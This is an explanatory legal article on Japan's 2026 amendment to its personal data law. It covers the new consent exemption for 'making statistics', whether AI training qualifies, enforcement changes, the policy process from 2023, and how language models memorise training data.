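# Japan's 2026 change to its personal data law for AI development

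## The January 2026 plan and the law it set out to change

On 9 January 2026 Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), published a plan to amend the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (the Act), the country's general privacy law since 2003. The plan, *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), would loosen some of the Act's rules and tighten others.

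The plan would loosen the rules on consent. Businesses could pass personal data to one another, or collect sensitive information that is already public, without asking the people concerned, if there was some assurance that the data would be used only for "making statistics". This legal term means analysing large amounts of information to produce general findings that aren't about any individual. A footnote in the plan extends the term to AI development that can be classified as making statistics. The plan would tighten the law elsewhere, most notably by letting the Commission impose administrative fines equal to what violators gained, a power it had never had. The Commission also wanted new rules on children's data, facial data and contractors.

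The press treated this as an AI story. Jiji Press, in *Japan Eyes Easing Personal Info Rules to Facilitate AI Development*, reported the same day that the bill would let companies train AI on certain kinds of personal information, including race and criminal and medical histories, without consent. The government planned to submit the bill to the session of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that would open on 23 January. MLex, in *Japan to amend data privacy law to facilitate AI training* (2026), reported that the Commission had finalised a draft amendment, but the Commission had finalised only a policy and the legal drafting was still to be done. Jiji's summary leaves out that the exemption applies only if the training counts as making statistics and the business uses the data for nothing else.

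The Cabinet approved a bill on 7 April 2026, and the House of Councillors, the upper house, gave it final approval on 10 July, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026, according to the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe's *令和8年改正個人情報保護法の公布* (2026). Its main parts must take effect by mid-July 2028, so the old rules still apply.

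### Four kinds of information

Nakazaki explains in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* that the questions that usually matter for a business handling personal data under Japan's Act are what purpose it has stated, whether it is going beyond that purpose, and whether it is sharing the data with someone else or sending it overseas. European privacy law, by contrast, requires a legal ground for every use. How strict Japan's rules are depends on the kind of information.

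Article 2(1) of the Act (*個人情報の保護に関する法律（抜粋）*, 2003) defines personal information, the broad category, as information about a living person that can identify them by name, date of birth or some other description. A completed application form for a supermarket loyalty card is personal information. Information that does not identify anyone by itself also counts if one can easily match it with other information to identify the person.

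That last clause covers more than people expect. Deleting the names from records doesn't let a company pass them on freely, though companies often assume it does. Watanabe's *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法* (2026), a guide for firms that compile statistics from other companies' data, explains that the test is whether the company handing over the records could match them with its own customer files, which it generally could. This applies even if the recipient would have no idea who anyone was. The Commission explained in 2019 that it takes this approach because the business that gathered the information has the first duty to protect the people in it.

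Personal data is personal information that a business holds in a searchable database. Once the supermarket types the loyalty card form into its customer system, the entry is personal data. The Commission explains in *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), an overview for other government bodies, that the rules for businesses centre on databases because handling information in that form poses a particular danger.

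Sensitive personal information (literally "special care-required" information) is information that could expose someone to discrimination or prejudice. Article 2(3) of the Act and a Cabinet Order list what it covers, and the Commission's *個人情報の保護に関する法律についてのガイドライン(通則編)の一部抜粋* (2016) reproduces both. The Act lists race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime. The Cabinet Order adds disabilities, the results of medical tests, treatment and prescriptions, and having gone through criminal proceedings as a suspect or defendant. The results of an employee's annual health check therefore count, as does an arrest, even if the case is dropped.

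The remaining category is personally referable information, which concerns a living person but doesn't identify them. Ishikawa, Kawai and Hattori (2026), in *Japan*, give cookies, location information and records of interests and preferences as typical cases. One example is the browsing history that an advertising network stores under a cookie ID without a name. The Act barely regulates such information until a business passes it to a recipient who can be expected to connect it with a known person. The business must then check that the person has agreed.

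### Where consent comes in

A business can do a good deal without anyone's consent. It has to specify what it will use personal information for, and notify people of that purpose or publish it, and after that it may use the information within the purpose. It needs prior consent in three situations:

- to use personal information beyond the stated purpose (Article 18), as when a shop that collected addresses for deliveries wants to use them for something unrelated;
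- to collect sensitive personal information (Article 20(2)), even for a purpose it has stated openly;
- to give personal data to a third party (Article 27(1)), meaning another organisation that will use the data for purposes of its own.

The main exceptions are similar across all three. One covers cases where a law or regulation provides for the disclosure. The Commission's Q&A on the Act gives the example of an inquiry from the police or prosecutors, which a company may answer without asking its customer, even if the answer includes sensitive information. The Commission also allows a company that has asked the police to guard its shareholders' meeting to give them a list of the shareholders it is worried about, with their names, addresses and holdings.

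Another exception covers the protection of life, body or property, and a further one covers public health and the healthy upbringing of children. Both apply only when it is difficult to get the person's consent, which businesses have found hard to show. The exception for academic research covers only universities, learned societies and similar institutions. According to the Commission's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026), a set of slides on the plan, a university hospital qualifies but an ordinary city hospital doesn't, although both do clinical research.

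Article 27 also lets a business provide personal data without consent if it files a notice with the Commission, makes the arrangement known in advance and stops providing a person's data if they object (the "opt-out" route). Consent is also not needed for recipients that don't count as third parties: a contractor who handles the data on the business's behalf, a company that takes over the business, and the members of a group that has announced in advance that it will use the data jointly.

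### Why AI developers had a problem

The Act has no provision on training AI. The law firm Miyake, in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), notes that general statistics that can't be traced to an individual have mostly fallen outside the Act. It adds that the Act's articles don't spell out what rules apply when a business acquires, uses or hands over data for large-scale analysis such as AI training. A developer could therefore be fairly comfortable about its finished product and still be in breach over how it handled the personal data used to make it.

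A crawler that copies millions of web pages will pick up sensitive personal information, such as a forum post about a named colleague's cancer or an old thread about a neighbour's conviction. Under Article 20(2), the developer needs consent to collect it. There is an exception for sensitive information that the person concerned, a public body or the press has made public, but it doesn't cover what private individuals post about each other, and a crawler can't easily tell the difference. In the BUSINESS LAWYERS interview *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), Katsuya Uga, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo and a specialist in administrative and information law, says that sensitive items are hard to filter out and that asking each person for consent is unrealistic, so conscientious companies hold back. This is a lawyer's judgement, without a count of abandoned projects, but it is a plausible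 account of how a rule that nobody can fully obey would work in practice.

The other problem is pooling data from several companies. If three recruitment sites want a developer to build one model of the job market from all their records, Article 27(1) requires each site to get consent from every user whose records it hands over. Watanabe points out that such services can have from several hundred thousand to tens of millions of users, and that nobody can realistically go back and ask them all. If only some users agreed, the model would be skewed, because it would describe only them.

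The Commission accepted this complaint. In its slides, it cited a growing demand for analysis across several companies' data. It thought consent was unnecessary because making and using statistics is unlikely to harm anyone once they have no remaining link to particular people. That argument is good for the finished statistics but weaker for the raw records, which one company must first send to another and which somebody could sell or misuse along the way. The plan therefore sets conditions on what a recipient may do with the data, with fines for breaking them.

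### Why hiring a contractor wasn't enough

As a workaround of sorts, each recruitment site could hire the developer to process its data. Article 27(5) doesn't treat a contractor as a third party, so users wouldn't have to consent. Watanabe calls this the standard arrangement under the existing law.

The Commission, however, takes a contractor to be a party that carries out the client's decisions about how to handle the data and has no purpose of its own. A contract with the right title doesn't help if the parties behave otherwise. In item 7-37 of its Q&A, the Commission treats any use for the contractor's own benefit as third-party provision, so the consent requirement applies again. This almost rules out the arrangement for an AI company, which usually wants the data to improve a model it will offer to others. Watanabe's list of uses that break the arrangement includes turning clients' data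 into training material, developing new services, and adding the data to the contractor's own database.

Under item 7-43, a contractor working for several clients may not match records of the same person from different clients. The developer in the example could count job applications by region and age group on each site, then add the three sets of totals, since this only enlarges the sample. It couldn't link a person's applications for warehouse jobs on one site to the same person's applications for driving jobs on another, and Watanabe thinks the sites' permission would probably not make this permissible. Watanabe reads item 7-37 to mean that the contractor should also keep each client's records in a separate environment and combine only the totals. This would prevent the developer from training a model on individual records from all three sites.

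Legal 500's *Japan* states the position less firmly, describing it as uncertain whether an AI service provider can count as acting on another company's behalf. It names this as one of two doubts that the reform apparently aimed to settle. The other concerned sensitive information in public sources. A cautious legal department would probably have acted the same way whether the position was firm or uncertain.

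Joint use did not help much either, because the companies would have to publish in advance who was taking part, what each wanted the data for and who was responsible for managing it. Watanabe considers this a poor fit for statistical services, where the participants change and their purposes are hard to fix at the start.

### A regulator with few powers

The Commission enforces these rules with a small staff. Its *個人情報保護法の基本* (2022) describes it as an independent agency whose members decide collectively, with strong guarantees of political neutrality. It supervises private businesses and, since April 2022, national government bodies, with local governments added in April 2023. Uga puts its staff at about 240 and doubts that they can catch every violation.

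When the Commission finds a violation, it can give guidance and advice. For stronger action, it normally has to start with a recommendation, a formal request to stop the violation and put things right. It can turn this into a binding order only if the business ignores the recommendation without good reason and an infringement of someone's important rights is imminent. It can skip the recommendation and issue an emergency order only if serious harm to people's rights has already happened. Uga considers these conditions far too strict, and the record, as Uga describes it, supports this view. The Commission has hardly ever issued orders, and had issued only one emergency order some twenty years after the system began.

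The Commission can order a violator to stop and to correct the violation, but it can't make the violator inform the people affected. It also can't give orders to anyone else, such as the cloud company that hosts an unlawful database.

The Commission also has no administrative fine with which to take away a broker's proceeds. Suppose a broker sells lists of names and telephone numbers to a buyer, knowing that the buyer resells to criminals. If the Commission issues a recommendation and the broker stops, the matter ends there, and the broker keeps the money. The Commission concedes this in its slides and adds that the people on the list can't do much either, because suing takes time and money and the harm is hard to undo afterwards.

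Criminal law covers part of the gap. Under Article 179, someone who provides or steals a business's database of personal information for wrongful gain faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000, and the company can be fined up to ¥100 million. Uga thinks such penalties hardly work in Japan because police and prosecutors are fully occupied with ordinary crime.

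## How the proposal formed, 2023 to January 2026

### The warning to OpenAI

On 1 June 2023 the Commission sent a warning to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as guidance under Article 147 of the Act. It published a summary the next day. The warning was the first such guidance to a generative AI platform, according to the Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023).

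The Commission's main demand was that OpenAI should not collect sensitive personal information without consent, whether about ChatGPT's users or about anyone else. For data gathered to train models, it wanted OpenAI to:

- take steps beforehand to keep sensitive information out of what it collects;
- leave out particular websites or suppliers during collection if the person concerned or the Commission asks, unless it has a good reason to refuse;
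- reduce any sensitive information that got in anyway, as far and as soon as possible after collection;
- delete whatever it still finds after that, or make it impossible to tell whom it concerns, before turning the material into a training dataset.

OpenAI was also not allowed to use sensitive information typed in by users who had opted out of training, and had to tell people in Japanese what it used their personal information for.

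These instructions don't quite fit together. Article 20(2) forbids OpenAI from collecting sensitive information without consent, so there should be nothing left to reduce afterwards. The Commission evidently expected a crawler to collect some anyway, and in effect tolerated this as long as OpenAI removed it quickly.

The Japanese regulator also chose a mild measure and did not halt any service. It said that it might do more if it found new concerns, as Komiya and Nussey (2023) also reported for Reuters. Italy, by contrast, had temporarily halted a generative AI service over possible breaches of European law, and let it resume once the provider had improved its transparency and users' rights, according to a joint statement by the G7 countries' privacy regulators.

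### A review every three years

The chance to change the law itself came from a review required by the Act's 2020 amendment, which took full effect in April 2022. Every three years, the government must review how the law is working and act if it sees a need. The review must take account of international developments, new technology and new industries that use personal information.

The Commission began its review in November 2023 by inviting organisations to give their views. Watanabe lists the hearings up to February 2024. Most were with business associations, including the European and American chambers in Japan, the online advertising industry and Keidanren, the country's most powerful business federation. Four local governments also appeared, but only one consumer organisation did. Hearings with academics and other experts followed in the spring.

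On 27 June 2024 the Commission published an interim report that covered children's data, biometric data, data brokers, penalties and the use of data without consent, mostly as matters for further study. The Commission then took public comments for a month and later counted 2,448 comments from 1,731 senders, all but 72 of them individuals. Of these, 1,486 were about generative AI, 52 were about administrative fines and 48 were about remedies for individuals, although organised groups were mostly arguing about penalties at the time. The count sorts comments by subject, not by position, so it doesn't measure support.

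### The fight over fines and lawsuits

The Commission gave the two most contested ideas, administrative fines and collective lawsuits, to a study group that met seven times between July and December 2024. In a collective lawsuit, a consumer organisation certified by the government sues on behalf of many people, either to stop a practice or to recover damages. Japan already allowed these lawsuits over unfair contract terms and misleading advertising. By March 2023, the certified organisations had made 966 demands for businesses to stop a practice and had gone to court over 85 of them.

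George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the group. The other six members were law professors from Kobe and Keio universities, a practising lawyer, a member of the Commission, a representative of a telecoms consumers' network and a specialist from a think tank. Three business federations and three consumer groups took part as interested parties. According to Watanabe, most members favoured a fine and the business side was on the defensive throughout. Keidanren complained that the membership was unfair.

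Keidanren strongly opposed the fine. It argued that the Commission hadn't analysed its own enforcement record to show where its existing powers fell short, and that its grounds for acting were so opaque that companies distrusted the Commission. It also said that a fine meant for a few bad actors would raise costs for every business and discourage them all from using data, when Japan was already falling behind in digital competitiveness. The Japan Association of New Economy, which represents online businesses, opposed the fine just as strongly. It said companies were already struggling to use data, and that nobody had made clear which cases a fine was meant to address.

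The consumer groups cited cases of personal data being misused. The operators of a recruitment site had sold employers estimates of how likely each student was to turn down a job offer, and a website had put the names and addresses of bankrupt people on an online map. The national association of consumer advisers said such offenders kept the money they made while their victims received nothing.

Several members of the study group took the consumers' side, as Watanabe records. One thought it obvious that a business that keeps the profit from a violation will do the same thing again. This member argued that evidence might help to set the size of a fine but wasn't needed to decide whether to have one. Another remarked that Keidanren kept asking for evidence but had produced nothing convincing of its own to show that fines would discourage the use of data. Members treated vague rules and weak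 enforcement as separate problems. They are, but companies have more to fear from a vague rule when breaking it carries a fine, so Keidanren's complaint deserved a better answer.

The same two business federations also strongly opposed collective lawsuits. Keidanren said that hackers backed by foreign states could get past reasonable defences, so a company might be sued over a leak it couldn't have prevented. The Japan Association of New Economy pointed out that anyone can read an unfair contract term, but outsiders can't easily tell how a company has handled its data. Two of the consumer groups wanted both kinds of lawsuit, because people rarely sue alone over a leak. The consumer advisers asked only for the power to stop unlawful practices. A member of the study group said that if Keidanren distrusted the Commission so much, it should welcome enforcement by someone else. The member also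 knew of no flood of abusive lawsuits under other laws that had introduced the same system, despite warnings at the time.

Money was a harder problem for the supporters. Japanese courts usually award between a few thousand and tens of thousands of yen per person for a leak. When a university gave the police the names, addresses and telephone numbers of people who had signed up for a lecture, the court awarded ¥5,000 each. A consumer organisation could easily spend more on such a case than it would recover, and most of these organisations depend on volunteers. The existing law on collective damages was little help because it covers distress only if people also claim a financial loss with the same cause, or if the business acted deliberately.

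By the last meeting, the Commission's staff had worked out a detailed design for the fine but not for collective lawsuits. The final report of 25 December mostly set out the arguments for and against the lawsuits. After the first meeting, Watanabe had put the chance of a fine at 80%, of lawsuits to stop a practice at 40% and of lawsuits for damages at 30%. In December, Watanabe put the chance of a fine at 100% and of collective lawsuits at about 10%.

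### A different test for consent

Meanwhile, the Commission had revisited why the law requires consent. Its staff interviewed 11 experts and 17 business, consumer and other organisations in November and December 2024, and the Commission summarised their answers in a paper of 22 January 2025.

Some saw consent as one of several ways to keep businesses in check. In their view, a business needed to involve people only when its use of their data directly affected them. Others saw consent as the exercise of a right to decide what happens to one's own data. Some in this second group thought the right had practical limits and could give way when data was used for statistics with no direct effect on anyone. Others in the group insisted that people should in principle be able to refuse even then.

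The Commission leaned towards the view of consent as a check on businesses. Its interim report had discussed exceptions to consent in terms of their value to society, the basis of existing exceptions for things like public health. It now proposed also considering whether a use directly affects the person's rights and interests. This change probably helped AI developers more than anything else in the review. A company training a commercial model would have trouble showing a public interest comparable to fighting an epidemic, but it can much more easily argue that learning general patterns from a million people's records doesn't directly affect any of them.

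The January paper had already raised the idea of dropping the consent requirement for making statistics, including AI development that could be classified as making statistics. The Commission turned this into a proposal in a paper of 5 February 2025. It cited the demand for joint analysis and the low risk from finished statistics, as it did again in its 2026 slides. It also outlined some safeguards. The companies would publish their names and what they meant to produce, and would agree in writing that the data was for this purpose only. The recipient would not be allowed to use the data for anything else or pass it on. A paper on new risks followed on 19 February, and on 5 March the Commission published its position on the whole review.

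The low-risk argument covers only some of the concerns raised in the interviews. The Commission's staff had asked about four dangers: that a business might judge or sort people by their data, contact them directly, expose things they wanted to keep private, or leave them with no control over their data. Many of those interviewed said that all four mattered. A rule that allows only general findings protects people well against being judged or contacted. It protects them less against exposure, since the raw records are still shared, and it does nothing about the loss of control, since nobody has to ask for their consent.

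The Commission had been more cautious about AI in June 2023, when it warned OpenAI and told the public that a generative AI service might train on personal information that people typed in, link it statistically with other information, and then reproduce it, correctly or not. This advice is hard to reconcile with treating AI development as a kind of statistics, and in 2026 the conflict became a dispute over whether trained models hold personal data.

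### The Cabinet takes it up

The government had its own reasons to want a new law. In December 2024, a panel under its council for digital reform began examining how medicine, finance and other industries could make more use of data. In April 2025, the Commission prepared slides on its review for the council's officials.

On 13 June 2025 the Cabinet adopted several policy documents, and the Commission later reprinted the passages that concerned it. In the yearly economic programme, the Cabinet promised a "virtuous circle" of data and AI, supported by new legislation on data use and an amended Act. In the regulatory reform plan, it told the Commission to reconsider the consent rules for making statistics, in nearly the same words as the Commission's own papers. In the plan for a digital society, it called for fines, orders and penalties that would not have an undue chilling effect on economic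 activity. That effect had been the business federations' main complaint.

The Cabinet therefore wanted looser consent rules and tougher enforcement in the same bill, so business groups couldn't bargain for only the part they liked. Watanabe had expected the Diet to pass an amendment by the middle of 2025, but in June the Cabinet was still only promising to reach a conclusion early.

AI policy became part of the process rather late. In May 2025 the Diet passed a law to promote the development and use of AI. It did not change the Act's consent rules, but it required the government to draw up a basic plan. The Cabinet approved this AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, with a subtitle about reviving Japan through "trustworthy AI". Under one item, the Commission was to work out consent rules that would ease "AI development that can be classified as making statistics" and ways to improve enforcement,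 and to get a bill to the Diet soon.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi then said at the end of the year that the government would amend the privacy law too, which got a good deal of attention. In a February lecture, *個人情報保護法第二次3年ごと見直しとデータ利活用関係法制の現状*, the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura (2026) connects the coverage to the item in the AI Basic Plan. The Commission had proposed the exception, with the same wording about AI, almost a year earlier, although to anyone who started following the story at this point it would have seemed to come from the government's AI strategy. The plan added political weight and some urgency to the proposal.

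### The January 2026 policy

The Commission published its policy seventeen days after the Cabinet approved the AI Basic Plan. It has four parts, all intended for one bill:

- **Using data:** no consent for making statistics, or for handling that plainly isn't against the person's wishes; easier use of the exceptions for safety and public health; and hospitals to count as research institutions.
- **New risks:** parents or guardians to give consent for children under 16; public notice when a business uses facial data; revised duties for contractors; and fewer compulsory notices to individuals after harmless leaks.
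- **Misuse:** a ban on obtaining contact details by deceit or misusing them, even when they don't identify anyone; and a duty on data brokers to check who is buying and why.
- **Enforcement:** quicker orders, a legal basis for asking companies such as web hosts to stop helping a violator, heavier criminal penalties, and administrative fines.

*個人情報保護法 いわゆる 3年ごと見直しの制度改正方針の公表* (Kawai and Ishikawa, 2026), a newsletter from the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, describes the policy as a reasonable attempt to deal with new problems within the existing framework and in line with other countries' practice. The fine is the clearest example of this alignment, since the European Union, Britain, California, China and South Korea already had one.

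On the same day, the Commission released a summary of comments from experts, business federations and consumer groups, and Watanabe went through it in a newsletter a week later. One commenter called the proposals a well-balanced package. Another wanted to go further and let companies use data whenever they had a "legitimate interest", as European law does. A third said consent was the basic principle in every situation. Some commenters would accept looser rules on consent only if fines and compensation made up for them.

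The comments on making statistics were more practical. Some people wanted companies to assess the risks beforehand, tell those affected, let them opt out, and delete the data when the work was done. Others worried that a public list of who shares what with whom could help hackers choose targets and reveal business secrets. That is a fair concern, but if nobody has to ask for consent, a published notice may be the only way for people to find out that their records were shared.

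Opinion was most divided on the fine. Supporters said that without one, global companies would deal with Japan last. Opponents said the conditions were unclear, and some companies feared being fined for minor or accidental breaches. A few commenters wanted to extend it to breaches of the rules on leaks and on children.

### What fell out along the way

Watanabe compared the policy with the Commission's position of March 2025 and found several omissions. The policy didn't mention the published notices and written agreements for making statistics. It no longer gave the performance of a contract as an example of handling that isn't against a person's wishes. It also didn't protect web hosts from being sued by a violator they had cut off, or penalise buyers who lie to data brokers. Watanabe wondered whether the Commission had changed its mind or left these out to save space. It was probably saving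 space, because all of these reappear in its slides of 27 January.

The January policy dropped the study group's proposed fines for security failures. Companies whose poor security let the data of more than 1,000 people leak would have been fined a percentage of their turnover. Watanabe had objected that this would punish companies for the result, however careful they had been. It was also hard to say what a company gains from weak security. Watanabe argued that the Commission would have to estimate the money saved and then the extra profit from having saved it, and that both figures would be fictions. In the January policy, the Commission explained that the fine was for businesses that collect personal information on a large scale and make substantial money by misusing or selling it.

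Itakura gives a reason to regret that the fine does not cover security violations, which are the kind the Commission has the most practice in handling. Most of its guidance to businesses has been about security, and it has hardly ever pursued anyone over consent or the purpose for which they use data. Itakura thinks extremely careless handling might still count as improper use, which can lead to a fine, but acknowledges that the exclusion can also be read as complete.

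The Commission limited the fine in two more ways. It had considered charging violators more than they gained, but set the fine at the amount of the gain. It also replaced the general offence of using personal information beyond the stated purpose with a narrower one, for businesses that obtain data for making statistics and then use it for something else or pass it on. Watanabe welcomed the removal of the general offence but doubted that every breach of the new exception would be serious enough to deserve a fine. That doubt seems misplaced for the cases in the Commission's slides, such as a company that obtains records for statistics and sells them as they are, because without consent, people's main protection is the promise to use the data only for statistics.

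Collective lawsuits were the largest measure dropped from the proposal. In March 2025 the Commission still recommended letting certified consumer organisations sue, both to stop unlawful practices and to recover damages. In January 2026 it decided not to introduce either kind of lawsuit in this review. It cited the state of cooperation between the parties concerned and the unsettled relationship between a law that protects individuals' rights and a system of lawsuits built for consumers.

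The remark about cooperation looks like a polite way of saying that business and consumer groups were no closer to agreeing than in 2024. The legal difficulty, as Watanabe explains, is that the existing system for collective damages covers only claims connected with a consumer contract. A person whose telephone number is on a broker's list has usually never had a contract with the broker. But the Diet could have written a separate rule for such cases, and the Commission had known about the gap since at least 2024, so the gap alone doesn't explain why the Commission gave up.

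Instead, the Commission wants individuals and companies to communicate better, with consumer organisations passing on people's concerns. It also promises to improve its telephone advice line, which took 22,103 calls and other inquiries in the year to March 2024, including 6,941 complaints. The Commission can learn about problems from the line, but the line can't get anyone compensated. People whose data a company has misused must still sue on their own, for what may be a few thousand yen. Watanabe doubts that the next three-year review will introduce collective lawsuits either.

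## April to July 2026: when AI training counts as making statistics

The bill that the Cabinet approved on 7 April 2026 defined "making statistics", a phrase from the Commission's papers, as a legal term in Article 2(13). Much of the reform depends on this definition, because the new exception to the consent rules covers AI training only if the training meets it.

Under the definition, which Miyake reproduces, making statistics means taking a large amount of information, extracting information about its component parts, and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing these to produce information about the trends or characteristics of the whole. The result can't be information about an individual. The Commission's rules must also list the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

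### The five elements

Watanabe divides the definition into five requirements, and an activity has to meet all of them.

To count as making statistics, processing has to start from a large amount of information. Article 2(13) sets no minimum, and Watanabe's two examples are far apart. Analysing the buying habits of 100,000 people counts, while judging one person's creditworthiness doesn't. A study of the 300 people in the country with some rare disease would be a hard case, because 300 records may not be a "large amount" and the people in them are easy to recognise.

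Making statistics has to involve extraction, comparison or some other analysis. Sorting customers by age and region would qualify, but writing a profile of one customer wouldn't. This requirement is worded much like the definition of "information analysis" in Japan's Copyright Act. Since a 2018 amendment, that Act has let people copy works for such analysis without permission, within limits, and AI developers rely on it to train their models. A Japanese lawyer would therefore easily interpret Article 2(13) as covering AI training.

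The result has to be about trends or characteristics of the information as a whole. Watanabe says patterns of disease or spending qualify, but a guess at one person's medical history does not.

More importantly, the result can't be information about an individual, and information can be about an individual without identifying anyone. For example, a spreadsheet row that reads "woman, 43, Sapporo, diabetes" describes one person even if nobody could ever discover who she is, so a file of such rows isn't a statistic. A table of totals can also fail this requirement. If it shows one case of HIV in a village of 200 people, the neighbours may well know whose it is. Watanabe warns against results broken down so finely that a reader can work out the person, shop or company behind a figure.

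Finally, the activity has to be of a low-risk type named in the Commission's rules. Watanabe expects analysis meant for discrimination, selecting people or sales approaches to fail this condition. The January policy had already announced the limit in a footnote. This condition gives the Commission considerable power, since strictly speaking nothing counts as making statistics until a rule names it, and the Commission can later narrow or widen the list without returning to the Diet.

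The two houses gave it slightly different advice about how to use that power. In a supplementary resolution, a non-binding statement on how the government should carry out the law, the House of Representatives committee asked that the concept not be interpreted so narrowly that its real scope shrinks. The House of Councillors committee asked only for an "appropriate" interpretation, and added that AI development should not be excessively discouraged and that people's rights needed proper protection. The second version is more balanced and gives less help to a developer with a borderline project.

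### Where AI comes in

Article 2(13) doesn't mention AI. The link comes from the January policy's footnote on AI, which the Commission had carried over from its February 2025 paper. The footnote is circular, since it includes only AI development "that can be classified as making statistics", so it's clear that some AI development counts but not which. In the Diet, the government confirmed that making statistics includes AI development, and both resolutions use the same phrase. The Commission writes and enforces the rules, so a developer can probably rely on this reading when dealing with the regulator, though a court could still read the article differently.

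One can reasonably argue that training is a kind of statistics, because a model, like an average, combines information from many records. Suppose a researcher uses the records of a million workers to calculate how much each extra year of schooling adds to their pay. The result is a single number that every record influences but that doesn't describe any individual worker. A language model is also a set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer's software adjusts gradually as it processes the training text. Any one document usually changes them only slightly.

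A single number relating schooling to pay is too small to contain anyone's employment record. A large language model has billions of parameters, enough to store general patterns and also a fair number of individual records. Whether training fits the definition of making statistics therefore depends partly on what the particular model has retained.

### Five uses of AI

Watanabe's working test is whether the output "returns to" an individual, whatever the company calls its project. The table applies the definition to five common uses. The government's answers are from the Diet, as Watanabe reports them.

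| Use | Government | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a general language model | AI development can count; no specific answer on pre-training | Likely to count (Miyake); can count (Watanabe) |
| Fine-tuning on one person's history | No specific answer | Probably doesn't count |
| Putting personal records into a prompt or retrieval system | No specific answer | Doesn't count if the output concerns an individual |
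| Scoring job applicants | Scoring individuals doesn't count | In principle, doesn't count |
| Predicting a named person's illness | No specific answer, but the answer on scoring points to no | Doesn't count, or is high-risk |

The lawyers' column in the table gives only one firm's view, since Watanabe co-wrote Miyake's newsletter with three others. It is still the fullest classification at hand, and most of the table would be nearly empty without it.

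Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments. Miyake includes it because the model picks up general patterns of language, grammar and knowledge of the world, and because the process doesn't create information about a particular person. This reasoning is awkward because much knowledge of the world is about people. If a user asks why a certain politician went to prison and the model explains, it has produced information about an individual. In its recorded answers, the government doesn't address this and concentrates on whether somebody could extract hidden records.

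Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Miyake thinks it may count as making statistics if it teaches the model general knowledge of a field, but that adapting a model to one person's tastes or past behaviour tends to produce information about that person. One person's history is also hard to describe as a large amount of information. Miyake draws a similar distinction for training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Training on anonymous ratings of general quality may count, but training on a particular user's preferences may not.

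Prompts and retrieval involve no training. An employee may paste a customer's file into a chatbot, or the system may look up the file in a company database and add it to the question. Miyake distinguishes both from pre-training and says they need a different legal basis. Watanabe's objection, in a later guide, is a little narrower and covers entering personal data to get output about each person. The difference would matter to a company that wanted a model to read 50,000 complaints and list the most common ones. That list wouldn't concern any individual, so Watanabe's version seems closer to the definition, which depends on the result and doesn't require a particular technique.

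The government said that scoring individuals and reusing the data for personalised advertising or sales do not count as making statistics, because the result is about an individual. Scoring job applicants therefore seems clearly excluded.

But a recruitment model is first trained and then used to score applicants, and this answer clearly covers only the scoring. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million past applications to learn what sort of person stays in a job. The training produces a general pattern. The model produces a score only later, when an employer runs a new applicant's CV through it. Watanabe puts AI that scores candidates outside the exception in principle, which suggests that a developer can't use the exception to build it either. But one could read the exception literally and argue that the training meets every requirement and only the scoring fails.

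The government's answer to another question leaves some room for the literal reading. Members of the Diet asked what would restrain a company from using the findings of AI development to decide whom to hire, lend to or insure, or what price to charge. The government pointed to the Act's existing ban on improper use and to the laws against discrimination in each field. If the definition already stopped companies from developing AI for such purposes, the government would probably have said so. Both resolutions asked the government to keep studying rules for profiling, including the inference of people's beliefs from what they browse and buy. For now, a developer who trains a hiring model under the exception takes a risk, because the developer's only purpose must be making statistics, and the Commission could reasonably conclude that the purpose is to score people.

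The same gap exists for illness, though it is harder to want it closed there. Watanabe places AI that infers a person's medical history outside the exception or in a high-risk group, but says that a tool showing users their own health risks needs careful examination. The minister in charge of the bill, a former emergency doctor, used follow-up scans for pancreatic cancer as an example of data that doesn't need names attached (whether hospitals should have to remove the names was disputed separately). The example only makes sense if training on such scans can count as making statistics, even though the finished tool is meant to tell whether a particular patient has cancer. So the exception probably covers training the tool, but it does not cover running it on a patient. This shouldn't be much of a problem for the hospital, since the ordinary rules let it use its own patients' records to treat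 them.

Watanabe also lists some kinds of processing that will remain hard to justify even under the exception, including matching records of the same person across several services. This would limit the three recruitment sites that wanted a single model of the job market, because following people from one site to another was the main thing they couldn't do through a contractor. Watanabe isn't obviously right, since the definition restricts the result, and a linked set of records is only an intermediate step. But if the Commission takes the same view in its rules, the companies will gain much less from pooling their data than seemed likely under the January plan.

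### Training doesn't anonymise data

The main objection came from expert witnesses at hearings in both houses, who wanted stronger protection. According to Watanabe, they argued that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) does not anonymise the data, so personal information used for training remains personal information afterwards. People may be able to recover records from the model or discover whose records were used to train it.

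Training data can be recovered from a model because the model memorises some of it. Training adjusts the model to predict the next fragment of text exactly. For ordinary sentences, it can do this by learning grammar and common facts. No general pattern helps it predict a stranger's telephone number, so it can only get the number right by storing it. Models memorise more when they are larger and when the same text appears many times in the training data. Someone who types the beginning of a memorised passage may get the rest of it back.

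In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of individual books the models had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a book and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. The largest models hadn't memorised most books. But for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens word for word.

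The 42% figure for Harry Potter is not an estimate for a patient's file, because the book is all over the internet and a patient's file normally isn't on it at all. The study shows that a model can memorise extensively even when its developers presumably didn't want it to, and that the amount varies enormously from text to text. This is awkward for a law that sorts activities into types, because two developers could do the same kind of pre-training and end up with models that retain very different things.

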